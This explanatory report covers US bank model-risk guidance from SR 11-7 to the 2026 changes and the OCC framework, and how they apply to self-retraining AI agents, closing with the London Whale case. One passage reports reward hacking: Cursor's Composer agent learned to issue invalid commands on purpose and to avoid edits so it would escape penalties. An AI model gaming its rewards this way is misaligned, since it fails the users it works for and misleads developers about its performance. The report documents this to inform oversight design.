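# Bank model risk guidance and AI agents that retrain themselves

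## Models, drift and agents that retrain themselves

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how high to set a card limit, which payments to stop as suspected fraud and how much capital to hold against losses. A model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. US bank supervisors therefore ask banks to have independent reviewers check their models, to monitor models in use and to restrict them when conditions change. The supervisors set out this approach in a 2011 guidance letter, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced in April 2026.

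These controls suit a model that stays the same from one check to the next, but some AI systems change between checks. An agent that retrains on new data every night, and keeps acting without human approval of each new version, may behave differently in June from the system that reviewers tested in January. The current guidance leaves open how far the controls can govern such an agent. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the letter, excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", so any requirements for these agents are inferences by analogy.

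### What a bank model is

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, has its own copy of the 2011 text. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has three parts, as a credit score shows. The input part collects an applicant's payment history, debts and income. The processing part is a formula that developers fitted to past borrowers. The reporting part turns the result into something a loan officer can use, such as a 4% chance of default within a year. The loan decision is outside the model, and a person, or a rule that a person wrote, still has to make it.

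Model risk is the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. A scoring model is wrong, for example, if its code treats a missing payment record as a clean one. Wrong use is harder to spot because the model itself can be sound, as when a bank applies a score it built for mortgages to credit cards. Under the FDIC text, a bank also misuses a model if it keeps using it after market conditions or customer behaviour have changed from those the model was designed for.

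Validation means checking a model's design, performance and limits, both before and during use. Under the 2011 guidance, validators should not have built the model, should not depend on it for their own results and should have no stake in the verdict. They review each model at least once a year and again when developers make a material change. Krishan Sharma, a model risk manager at Citigroup, argues in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that the standard validation tools rely on a model being stable between reviews. A system that recalibrates itself, he notes, can change its behaviour materially without a formal redevelopment that would trigger a new review.

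### Concept drift and input drift

Banks retrain models because the world changes after the training data is collected. Let x be what the bank knows about a customer and y the outcome the model predicts, here default within 12 months. P(x) is the mix of customers, and P(y|x) is the probability of default for a customer with given characteristics. Input drift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x).

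A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose a bank has 10,000 card customers and its model has one input, whether a customer uses more than half of their credit limit. Two thousand do, and 10% of them default within the year. The other 8,000 default at a rate of 2%. The model has both rates right, so it predicts 200 + 160 = 360 defaults.

Now suppose prices rise, more people rely on their cards, and the number of heavy users doubles to 4,000. Heavy users still default at 10% and light users at 2%. Defaults rise to 400 + 120 = 520, which is also what the model predicts given the new mix. With this kind of change, called input drift, the bank loses more money than before, but the score is still correct for every customer.

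In a case of concept drift, the mix is back to 2,000 heavy users and 8,000 others, but heavy users now default at 18%, perhaps because a wave of layoffs has hit them hardest. Defaults again come to 360 + 160 = 520. This time the model still predicts 360 in total, because the inputs look as they did last year. The error shows up only in the outcomes, which the bank has to wait for. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes more generally that detecting changes in P(y|x) typically requires labelled data, meaning cases whose outcome is already known.

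Real portfolios usually show some of both kinds of drift. Input drift can also do harm. If the bank had seen only a handful of heavy users when it fitted the model, the 10% estimate was little better than a guess, and the bank now applies it to 4,000 people.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls the same two cases "real concept drift" and "virtual drift". According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some researchers call the virtual kind "data drift", and some reserve "concept drift" for continuous change and call an abrupt change "concept shift". In a bank policy, "monitor for drift" can therefore mean monitoring only the inputs, which would have missed the layoffs.

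Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, a new relation replaces the old one at a single moment, as when a government suspends debt collection from the first of the month. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while and more and more cases follow the new one, as when customers move one by one to a rival's instalment plan and keep the bank's card as a last resort. Incremental drift is a smooth change with no clear boundary, such as default risk rising slowly as real wages fall. In recurring drift, a relation seen before returns.

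*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes recurring drift among its types of drift, but *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) would exclude predictable forms because a pattern such as summers being hotter than winters is part of the concept. The disagreement has some practical importance for banks. If card arrears rise every January, the model's designers should include the month as an input rather than leave the system to relearn the pattern each winter.

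Borrowers can cause concept drift. One participant interviewed for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, said customers had worked out that using their accounts often raised their credit limits. Once customers know this, heavy account use no longer indicates what it did when the lender fitted the model. The lender responded by adding other inputs.

Retraining helps with all this, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive windows of data, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that really are fraud with the share of frauds caught. Between the first window and the last, F1 fell by 24% to 30% across the models. The share of fraud in the data also fell, from 3.49% to 3.13%, which makes fraud harder to find but probably explains only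 part of the decline. Retrained models stayed 6.4% to 9.5% ahead of the fixed model. In the last window, the best retrained model scored 0.22 and the fixed model 0.20, and every retrained model kept getting worse as later data came in.

### How a system in use can change

Banks can update a system already in use in several ways. The difference that matters for governance is whether a person still reviews the new version before it replaces the old one.

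Scheduled refitting is the most familiar form of retraining. Every month or year, developers fit the same formula to newer data, compare the result with the version in use and submit the new version for approval. A person can still decide whether it goes live, though that review may be brief. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of practice at banks there, treats retraining on more recent data as a lesser change that may need only a performance check, whereas a new model architecture may need an in-depth revalidation.

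An alarm, rather than a fixed schedule, can trigger retraining. *ChequeMark* (2026), which presents a fraud model for business deposits, proposes an alert whenever the model's average accuracy over 30 days falls more than 5% below its baseline. Staff would then have to approve a refit on 12 months of labelled data. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), an industrial case study on forecasting computing capacity, refitting in response to alarms cut the time spent on updates with little loss of accuracy, although in at least one case the model on a regular schedule did significantly better. Even with an alarm, the stale model goes on making predictions until the new one is live, a delay that *When to Retrain* (2026) stresses.

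With updating after every observation, or every night, the approver normally disappears. A fixed rule turns the present version and the new data into the next version:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), D(t))

Here θ(t) stands for the model's parameters on day t, D(t) for the data that arrived that day, and U for the rule, called the update procedure from here on. People choose U once, and after that each new version replaces the last without anyone approving it. A bank could in principle have a reviewer approve each nightly version in the morning, but the reviewer would have a few hours to do it and would have to do it again the next day.

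Reinforcement learning from live use is a special case in which the new data are the results of the system's own actions. The developers attach a number, the reward, to each result, and training makes high-reward actions more frequent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple version from a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

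0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Nobody programs the threshold into the model; it follows from the rewards.

The method works properly only with data from the version being trained, so each new version has to go out to users before the next training step can begin. A human approval step would therefore slow down learning as well as deployment.

Finally, an agent can change while its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same. Many agents built on language models keep notes from earlier tasks, or work from written instructions that staff or the agent itself can edit. An agent that stores the note "customers who phone about fees usually pay late" and reads it before its next decision now decides differently. There may be no new version for anyone to approve. If staff write the instructions, the bank can review each edit like any other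 change. If the agent writes its own memory, no one approves the change, and a control that only compares files of weights will not detect it.

From here on, "online retraining" means automatically updating a system in use with new data, without a human approving each update. Nightly updates and reinforcement learning from live use normally count. Refits triggered by a schedule or an alarm count only if the bank lets the new version go live automatically.

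### From estimating to acting

An agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing estimates. For example, after estimating a 4% chance of default as a credit model would, an agent might also raise the customer's credit limit and tell them. Sharma doubts that the 2011 definition of a model, which stresses producing estimates, is broad enough to cover systems that also initiate actions.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, used four levels of agent autonomy in a survey published in October 2026, which DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises. At the lowest level, agents support human decisions. At the second, they carry out actions within predefined rules. At the third, they need human approval for certain actions only. At the highest, they start and complete actions with little human involvement in real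 time.

These levels describe who approves an agent's actions, not who approves updates to it. A bank might have staff confirm every limit change that an agent proposes, yet let the agent retrain each night without anyone reviewing the update. It might also let an agent act without approval but keep its weights fixed for a year. The hard case is an agent that both acts and retrains without approval.

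The credit-line agent is an invented example of that case, used throughout. It raises and lowers the card limits on 400,000 accounts without human approval, and it retrains every night on the latest data. Twelve months after each decision, it learns whether the customer has defaulted. This wait is called the label delay. By the time the bank finds out whether a limit was a mistake, 365 newer versions have followed the one that set it. The agent's decisions also affect the data it learns from. If it cuts a customer's limit to $500, it never observes what would have happened at $5,000.

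### How common online retraining is

No bank appears to have publicly documented an agent like this one, which changes customers' terms and retrains without a human approving each version. The closest evidence is in a paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. According to the paper, some banks there automatically update certain AI systems, such as those for fraud detection, where scammers keep changing their methods to avoid being caught. Some of the banks call this "dynamic AI". The banks have to justify the automatic updating and define what may change without review. For example, they may allow new data but not a new architecture. They also add checks on data quality and set stricter monitoring thresholds. The paper does not give the number of banks or the frequency of updates, and it does not describe these systems as agents. Still, it shows that some banks were retraining models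 online by late 2024, at least for fraud detection.

Other public accounts mostly describe systems that people help retrain, or that have no retraining in operation yet. *ChequeMark* had no retraining pipeline running when its paper appeared, and it warns that frequent retraining can itself degrade performance. *zScore-N* (2026), a reputation score for cryptocurrency wallets, rules out training on live traffic. Its designers retrain it offline and release each version as a fixed file, so that a bad training run cannot become "a bad production hour". For credit, *Risk, Data, Alignment* reports that one of Kenya's large banks updated its behavioural models every month for all loan categories, while another lender did so less regularly. Two lenders in one country give little basis for generalising. *When to Retrain* describes periodic retraining as the common default for machine learning in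 production and lists nightly refits among the usual practices, but it gives no count, and nobody seems to have published one for US banks.

There is even less on trading models. A Financial Times report of November 2026, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own. That restriction does not show how often they refit the models that inform their traders' decisions.

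The surveys of agents cited here don't cover retraining either. Of the 105 firms that completed the full UK questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. According to DIGIT, only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. In a global survey discussed in *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, about 21% of financial firms had moved beyond the pilot stage with agents. Burges Salmon suspects that most of these are fintech companies. These figures suggest that a credit-line agent's freedom to act alone would make it an outlier today, regardless of how it learns.

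Outside banking, some commercial agents are already retrained online. The best-documented case is Tab, the suggestion model from Cursor, the company behind the code editor above. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. Most other providers of language models at the time released a new one every few months. The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, calls it the first production service to be successfully improved in this way.

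By March 2026 Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, a full agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of automatic tests. These tests are an approval gate, meaning that the new version replaces the old one only if they show no significant regression. A new version can go live as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person also signs off each release.

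The cycle has gone wrong at least twice. Composer's developers at first discarded any training example in which the agent had issued an invalid command. A discarded example could not earn a bad reward, so training pushed Composer towards issuing broken commands on purpose when a task looked likely to fail. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, and the rate of editing began to fall. The developers fixed the rewards both times. They noticed the second problem through monitoring, which suggests that faulty versions had already passed the gate and reached users.

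Jackson and colleagues put the wait for a user's reaction at under an hour for most tasks, so learned bad behavior shows up in the data the same day. The credit-line agent would get the same kind of correction only after a year.

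## What US guidance says, from SR 11-7 to the 2026 changes

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. The FDIC adopted the text in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the guidance.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is a five-page cover letter that summarizes the guidance in a 21-page attachment, which the FDIC also adopted. The letter omits two passages from the attachment that are important for a model that keeps changing, one on reviewing recalibrated models and one on who may alter a model's code.

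### What counts as a model, and who may challenge it

The 2011 definition of a model covered formulas fitted to data and also methods based on expert judgment, as long as the result was a number. If a lender's analysts graded a company's management from 1 to 5 and a formula turned the grades into a probability of default, the method counted as a model. Purely qualitative methods fell outside the definition, but the agencies added in a footnote that banks should keep them under rigorous control too.

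The guiding principle is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. The agencies said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they work apart from the developers and their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. They need to understand the business as well as the mathematics, so someone validating a card model should also know how card customers behave. The agencies suggested judging influence by the record. Validators probably have influence if their findings have led the bank to change models or how it uses them, and an impressive job title is weak evidence of influence if that has never happened.

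The agencies put less trust in challenges from a model's users, who rarely object to errors that benefit them. For example, a card division that earns interest on large balances has little reason to complain about a model that raises credit limits too readily. Users may even take good results as a sign that model risk is low.

However, the 2011 guidance allows developers to do some of the validation work themselves if an independent party reviews that work critically and carries out further checks.

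### The three parts of validation

Validation in the 2011 text consists of an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. Validators review the developers' evidence for their choice of data, variables and method, and compare the method with alternatives. They also run sensitivity analyses. For example, they might raise every applicant's income by 1% and check that the predicted default rates fall slightly. A large change would suggest that the model is unstable. Validators also test extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

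Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank first uses the model for real business. Staff check that the data are accurate and complete and that the code is correct. Only approved people may change the code, and the bank logs every change so that auditors can trace it. This rule fits online retraining poorly because the passage on code does not mention parameters, which can change every night while the code, including the update procedure, stays the same all year.

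Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's outputs with those of another model or with outside data such as credit bureau records. The bank can also learn from overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or consistently produce better results than the model, the model probably needs revision. An agent that acts without human approval gives staff few chances to override it, so the bank gets little of this evidence where it relies on the model most.

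Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what later happened. One form of it is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 customers a 4% chance of default within a year. The expected number of defaults is 40. If customers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

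About 95% of the time, the count should then fall within two standard deviations of 40, or between 28 and 52. If 61 customers default, the bank has to find out whether the developers left out an important factor, specified the formula wrongly or were unlucky. In practice, customers do not default independently, since a recession hits many of them at once. The true range is therefore wider, which makes it harder to tell whether a high count comes from a flawed model or a bad year.

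A back-test has to cover the model's full forecast horizon, so a 12-month forecast takes 12 months to test. In the meantime, the agencies wanted banks to track early-warning measures from shortly after launch. For a credit card model, one measure could be the share of new accounts already a month behind on payments. The agencies insisted that these measures complement back-testing and cannot replace it.

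That works well enough for a model refit once a year. If a model retrains every night, the bank will have stopped using each version long before its back-test is finished.

### When a changed model needs a new review

The yearly review in the 2011 text can be light, since reviewers may simply affirm the earlier validation work. The agencies called full revalidation at a fixed interval "generally good practice" and let each bank choose the interval.

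The agencies treated changes to a model according to their size. A material change in structure or technique, or any redevelopment, needed validation before the new version went into use. Adjustments and recalibrations, which change a model's numbers but not its design, needed independent review and were supposed to err on the side of caution. The agencies did not define "material", state whether the review of a recalibration had to come before the new version went live, or address small changes that add up to a large one.

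SR 11-7 described a test for adjusted models called parallel outcomes analysis. The bank compares forecasts from both the original and the adjusted model with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model is no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original.

Applying these rules to nightly retraining requires some inference. A strict reading treats each night's update as a recalibration that needs its own independent review, which means 365 reviews a year. A looser reading treats the update procedure as part of the model, so the model does not change materially unless people change the procedure.

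The wording supports the strict reading, since the text calls for independent review of recalibrations and makes no exception for routine ones. However, the sentence follows a passage on models with significant errors, so the agencies may not have had routine refits in mind. The passage on internal audit gives the looser reading some support. Auditors check that the bank has clearly documented its procedures for updating models and that staff follow them, which suggests that a bank can examine an update procedure in its own right, but not that doing so removes the need to review the resulting models.

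### Limits on use

Under the 2011 text, banks should also limit how they use their models, because validation cannot remove all model risk. These limits often follow from testing. For example, if tests show that a card model is unreliable for customers with less than six months of payment history, the bank can stop using it for them, give it less weight or develop a different approach. Risk-control staff need the authority to impose these limits, and monitoring should show when a model is approaching the edge of the range in which it works.

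Limits on a model's use can also make up for missing evidence. If validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has fixed them. If validation before first use is not feasible, for example because there is too little data, the bank may use the model with other controls in place, provided it documents the gap and tells users and senior management. Control staff may also grant temporary exceptions from the usual validation procedures, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the work. These provisions are the closest the 2011 text comes to addressing a model version that was retrained overnight and has no outcomes yet.

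Some banks add a safety margin to their models' estimates, such as an extra percentage point on every predicted default rate. The agencies accepted such margins but warned that an initially cautious assumption may not stay cautious. The warning matters more when a model retrains nightly, because the estimates to which the margin is added keep changing.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a 12-page text. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. The wording is softer throughout. In 2011 the agencies told banks what they "should" do, while the new Federal Reserve text mostly describes what "sound practice" involves.

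A model is now a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories no longer count. A credit score fitted by regression is still a model, but a rule that halves the credit limit of anyone who misses two payments is not. The agencies also narrowed model risk to adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition had no such limit and included damage to a bank's reputation.

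The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC had already said in Bulletin 2025-26, issued in October 2025, that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

For banks of any size, how much scrutiny a model deserves now depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's decisions, and portfolio size is one way to measure it. Models whose purpose is to help manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements rank higher. For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A model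 that sets limits on 400,000 card accounts would presumably be material at most banks. The agencies also consider a model's inherent risk, which increases with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. They do not list how often a model changes as a factor in either materiality or inherent risk.

The 2026 guidance drops the annual review and the rule that banks validate material changes before using them. The timing, nature and frequency of validation now depend on several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes". That phrase bears more directly on online retraining than any other in the 2026 text, but it settles little. A validator could reasonably cite it as a reason to check a nightly retrained model more often than a fixed one, and a developer could just as reasonably cite the "practical constraints" in the same sentence as a reason not to validate every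 version.

Validation should still generally come before first use. The 2011 guidance made an exception when validation was not feasible, with lack of data as the main example, while the 2026 text gives the example of an urgent business need. A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and decide on suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2026 text gives no deadline for completing the validation.

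The agencies also give less weight to how a bank organises its departments. Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective, but the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review. If a model is hard to justify from theory, as many machine learning models are, validators can compare it with other models or use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result.

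Several more specific controls became vaguer or disappeared:

| Control | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to code | Only approved people make them, and the bank logs each one | No specific provision |
| Overrides | The bank studies the reasons and the results | No specific provision |
| Inventory of models | Includes restrictions on use, validation dates and how long each model should remain valid | Includes enough information to understand the risks |
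| Internal audit | Tests whether staff follow the documented procedures for updating models | Where a bank uses it, evaluates whether practices are rigorous and follow policy |
| Board of directors | Holds ultimate responsibility; the board or its delegates review policies every year | No stated role |

The change with the widest effect is the new text's statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Criticism here means an examiner's formal finding that a bank has a weakness to correct. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Unsafe or unsound practice is a broad standard in US banking law that covers conduct exposing a bank to abnormal risk of loss. An examiner should therefore not criticise a bank merely for skipping a back-test,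 but could still act if the omission left the bank open to serious losses.

Formally, the 2011 text was only guidance too. But American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that has agencies submit their rules to Congress. The piece also predicts that examiners will keep asking questions regardless of what the guidance excludes. They seem to be doing so, since PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters story from June, reports that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations.

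### Where footnote 3 leaves a retraining agent

Footnote 3 of the 2026 text excludes generative and agentic AI but applies the guidance's principles to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls on any system that the guidance leaves out.

Whether a model retrains makes no difference to this test. The guidance covers a model that predicts card defaults, retrains every night without anyone approving the update and sends its estimates to a credit officer, because the model does not generate text or images and does not act. An agent that uses the same model, with the same nightly updates, to change customers' limits by itself is out of scope. The guidance therefore leaves out the riskier system. The two systems' estimates may be identical, but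 a bad one can do more harm when no credit officer reviews it before a customer's limit changes.

The agencies do not define "agentic", so the boundary is less clear than this example makes it look. A bank could reasonably treat the model that estimates default risk inside the agent as a separate model, which would keep that model in scope. Validators would then check its estimates, but the guidance would not cover what the agent does with them or how its actions affect the data it later learns from.

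Another bank might feed the nightly estimates into a fixed table that raises the limit by 10% whenever the predicted risk is below 2%. Lenders automated such decisions long before anyone spoke of AI agents, and the new definition of a model excludes deterministic rules like this table. In practice, the bank has to classify its own system. The 2011 text had no exclusion for agents, and its definition would have covered at least the default estimates in all of these cases.

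### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. It announced the framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, following an executive order published in October. The OCC's definition adds the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities," but the term does not imply abilities beyond those of humans, and an ordinary machine learning model that detects fraud would qualify.

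The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI. The uses it lists include credit decisions. The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase.

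A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency it has transferred to the system and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. By the same reasoning, the credit-line agent would call for more control than its default model would if that model only advised a credit officer, though footnote 3 has the opposite effect.

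The framework also takes account of systems that keep changing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems. But banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to a use's potential consequences, its rate of change, its non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and its reliance on "third-party or continuously updated models". "Continuously updated" may refer mainly to models that vendors change remotely, but it applies equally well to a model that a bank retrains every night.

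As with the April passage on timing, it is unclear which way a bank should adapt. A high rate of change could justify reviewing models weekly instead of annually, or checking a few versions instead of all of them. Independence is a more surprising item on the list, given its place in the 2011 text. Perhaps the OCC was thinking of practical difficulties, since an independent reviewer can hardly examine a new version by hand every night.

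Other parts of the framework are more concrete. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what an agent is allowed to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. People can oversee an agent either by approving its actions beforehand or by watching it, as long as they are able to step in in practice. Monitoring thresholds may reflect how fast the system changes, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For more autonomous or consequential uses, the bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover.

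The OCC's framework is optional for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI against it. Morrison Foerster thinks the framework still gives banks some insight into what examiners are likely to consider. The OCC issued it alone, so it does not apply to examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

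In April 2026 the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites public comment and often precedes new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

In 2021 the agencies, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), asked for comments on AI and machine learning in finance through the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), a notice from November, concerns a separate proposal that could affect agents that banks buy from vendors.

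## The case for approving every version before use

The traditional approach is to treat each changed version of a model as a new model. Developers train it offline, freeze it and give it to reviewers who did not build it. The bank releases it only after the reviewers approve it. The bank can retrain as often as it likes, but no update reaches customers automatically.

The main argument for approving every version before use is that a test result applies to the version that reviewers tested. If they measure the errors of Monday's version, someone still has to check Tuesday's, even though it probably behaves in much the same way.

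Freezing a version also makes its outcomes easier to interpret. Suppose the credit-line agent changes 2,000 limits a night and 3% of those customers default within a year. The bank expects 60 defaults from one night's version, with a standard deviation of about 7.6, calculated as for a back-test, so any count from 45 to 75 is unremarkable. A version that produced a fifth more defaults than predicted would probably escape notice. If the bank keeps one version for 91 days, it has 182,000 decisions to study, with 5,460 expected defaults and a standard deviation of about 73. Even 3% more defaults than predicted would then stand out. Both ranges widen if defaults come in waves, but the frozen version is still easier to assess. The bank could pool the results of 91 nightly versions, but it would then be measuring their average and could not tell which of them went wrong.

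### What each step of a release catches

Suppose the bank releases a new version of the agent every quarter. Developers first take a fixed copy of the data. Checks at this stage catch missing records and accounts too recent to have an outcome, which a poorly written program would count as customers who did not default.

Developers train the model on most of the data and hold back the rest for testing. According to the Consumer Bankers Association (2021), which represents US retail banks, testing on a random held-back sample reveals overfitting, where the model has learned chance patterns in its training data. Testing on a sample from a different period reveals whether the model relies on patterns that held only while the bank was collecting the training data.

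Next, the developers freeze the version. They store its weights, code, and any instructions or notes that the agent reads, and record a digital fingerprint of the files. This helps prevent staff from installing a different version from the one reviewers tested.

Independent reviewers then question the choice of data and method, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs respond sensibly. They can also find problems that no test was designed to detect. For example, if the agent has started to raise limits for customers who phone often, its average accuracy may have improved, and the fault will surface only if someone asks why it is raising those customers' limits.

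In a parallel run, the new version receives live cases, but its decisions have no effect. Comparing its decisions with those of the current version catches installation faults, such as a data feed that supplies monthly income where the model expects annual income. It also shows how much would change on release day. It cannot show how customers would respond to limits they never received, so the bank may first release the new version to a few thousand accounts. KPMG's *How AI is changing model risk management* (2026) recommends such "canary releases", with criteria for returning to the earlier version.

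Finally, someone with the authority to reject the new version signs the approval, and the bank resets any limits that depend on the model's output. JPMorgan Chase neglected to reset its limits in 2012, at great cost.

### The London Whale

The "London Whale" was the market's nickname for a JPMorgan trader whose positions were large enough to move prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the case from interviews, recorded calls and nearly 90,000 documents.

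JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion in excess deposits. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. One of its main risk measures was value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. The bank calculated it by averaging the worst 33 results from the previous 264 trading days. The office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million.

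In 2011 management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank needs. The direct way to do this was to sell risky positions. In December, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent his superior a plan to cut the total by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models. Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed a new version of one of these, the VaR model, in about two months. He had never built one before and told the Subcommittee that he felt rushed.

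The traders kept buying. On January 16, 2012, the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. Staff expected the new model to cut the office's VaR by 44% within days, so the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month instead of ordering the traders to reduce their positions. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (QR was the bank's quantitative research group).

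The bank approved the model on January 30 and applied it from January 27. For that day, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one $66 million. Hagan had written that his method should generally produce higher figures. He later said he never fully understood the old model and did not know exactly why his gave lower results. The Subcommittee found no sign that the reviewers questioned the drop at the time.

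The review was weak in other ways. The bank's Model Review Group had found operational and mathematical problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set deadlines and the developers never finished the work. JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months. This time the reviewers did not compare the two models' results, and they did only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more.

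Hagan then ran the model himself, often spending hours a day entering data by hand. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the bank's own report that he copied and pasted figures from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rate that rose from 2% to 3%, the correct result is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The sum is always twice the average, so the mistake halved every change and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The model also included a component that the reviewers had never tested.

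Staff had suggested lowering the office's limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but management left it at $95 million. The traders could therefore take much more risk before reaching it. The portfolio's net notional value, the face amount of the contracts after offsetting opposite positions, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On April 6 the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May and, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, restated the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

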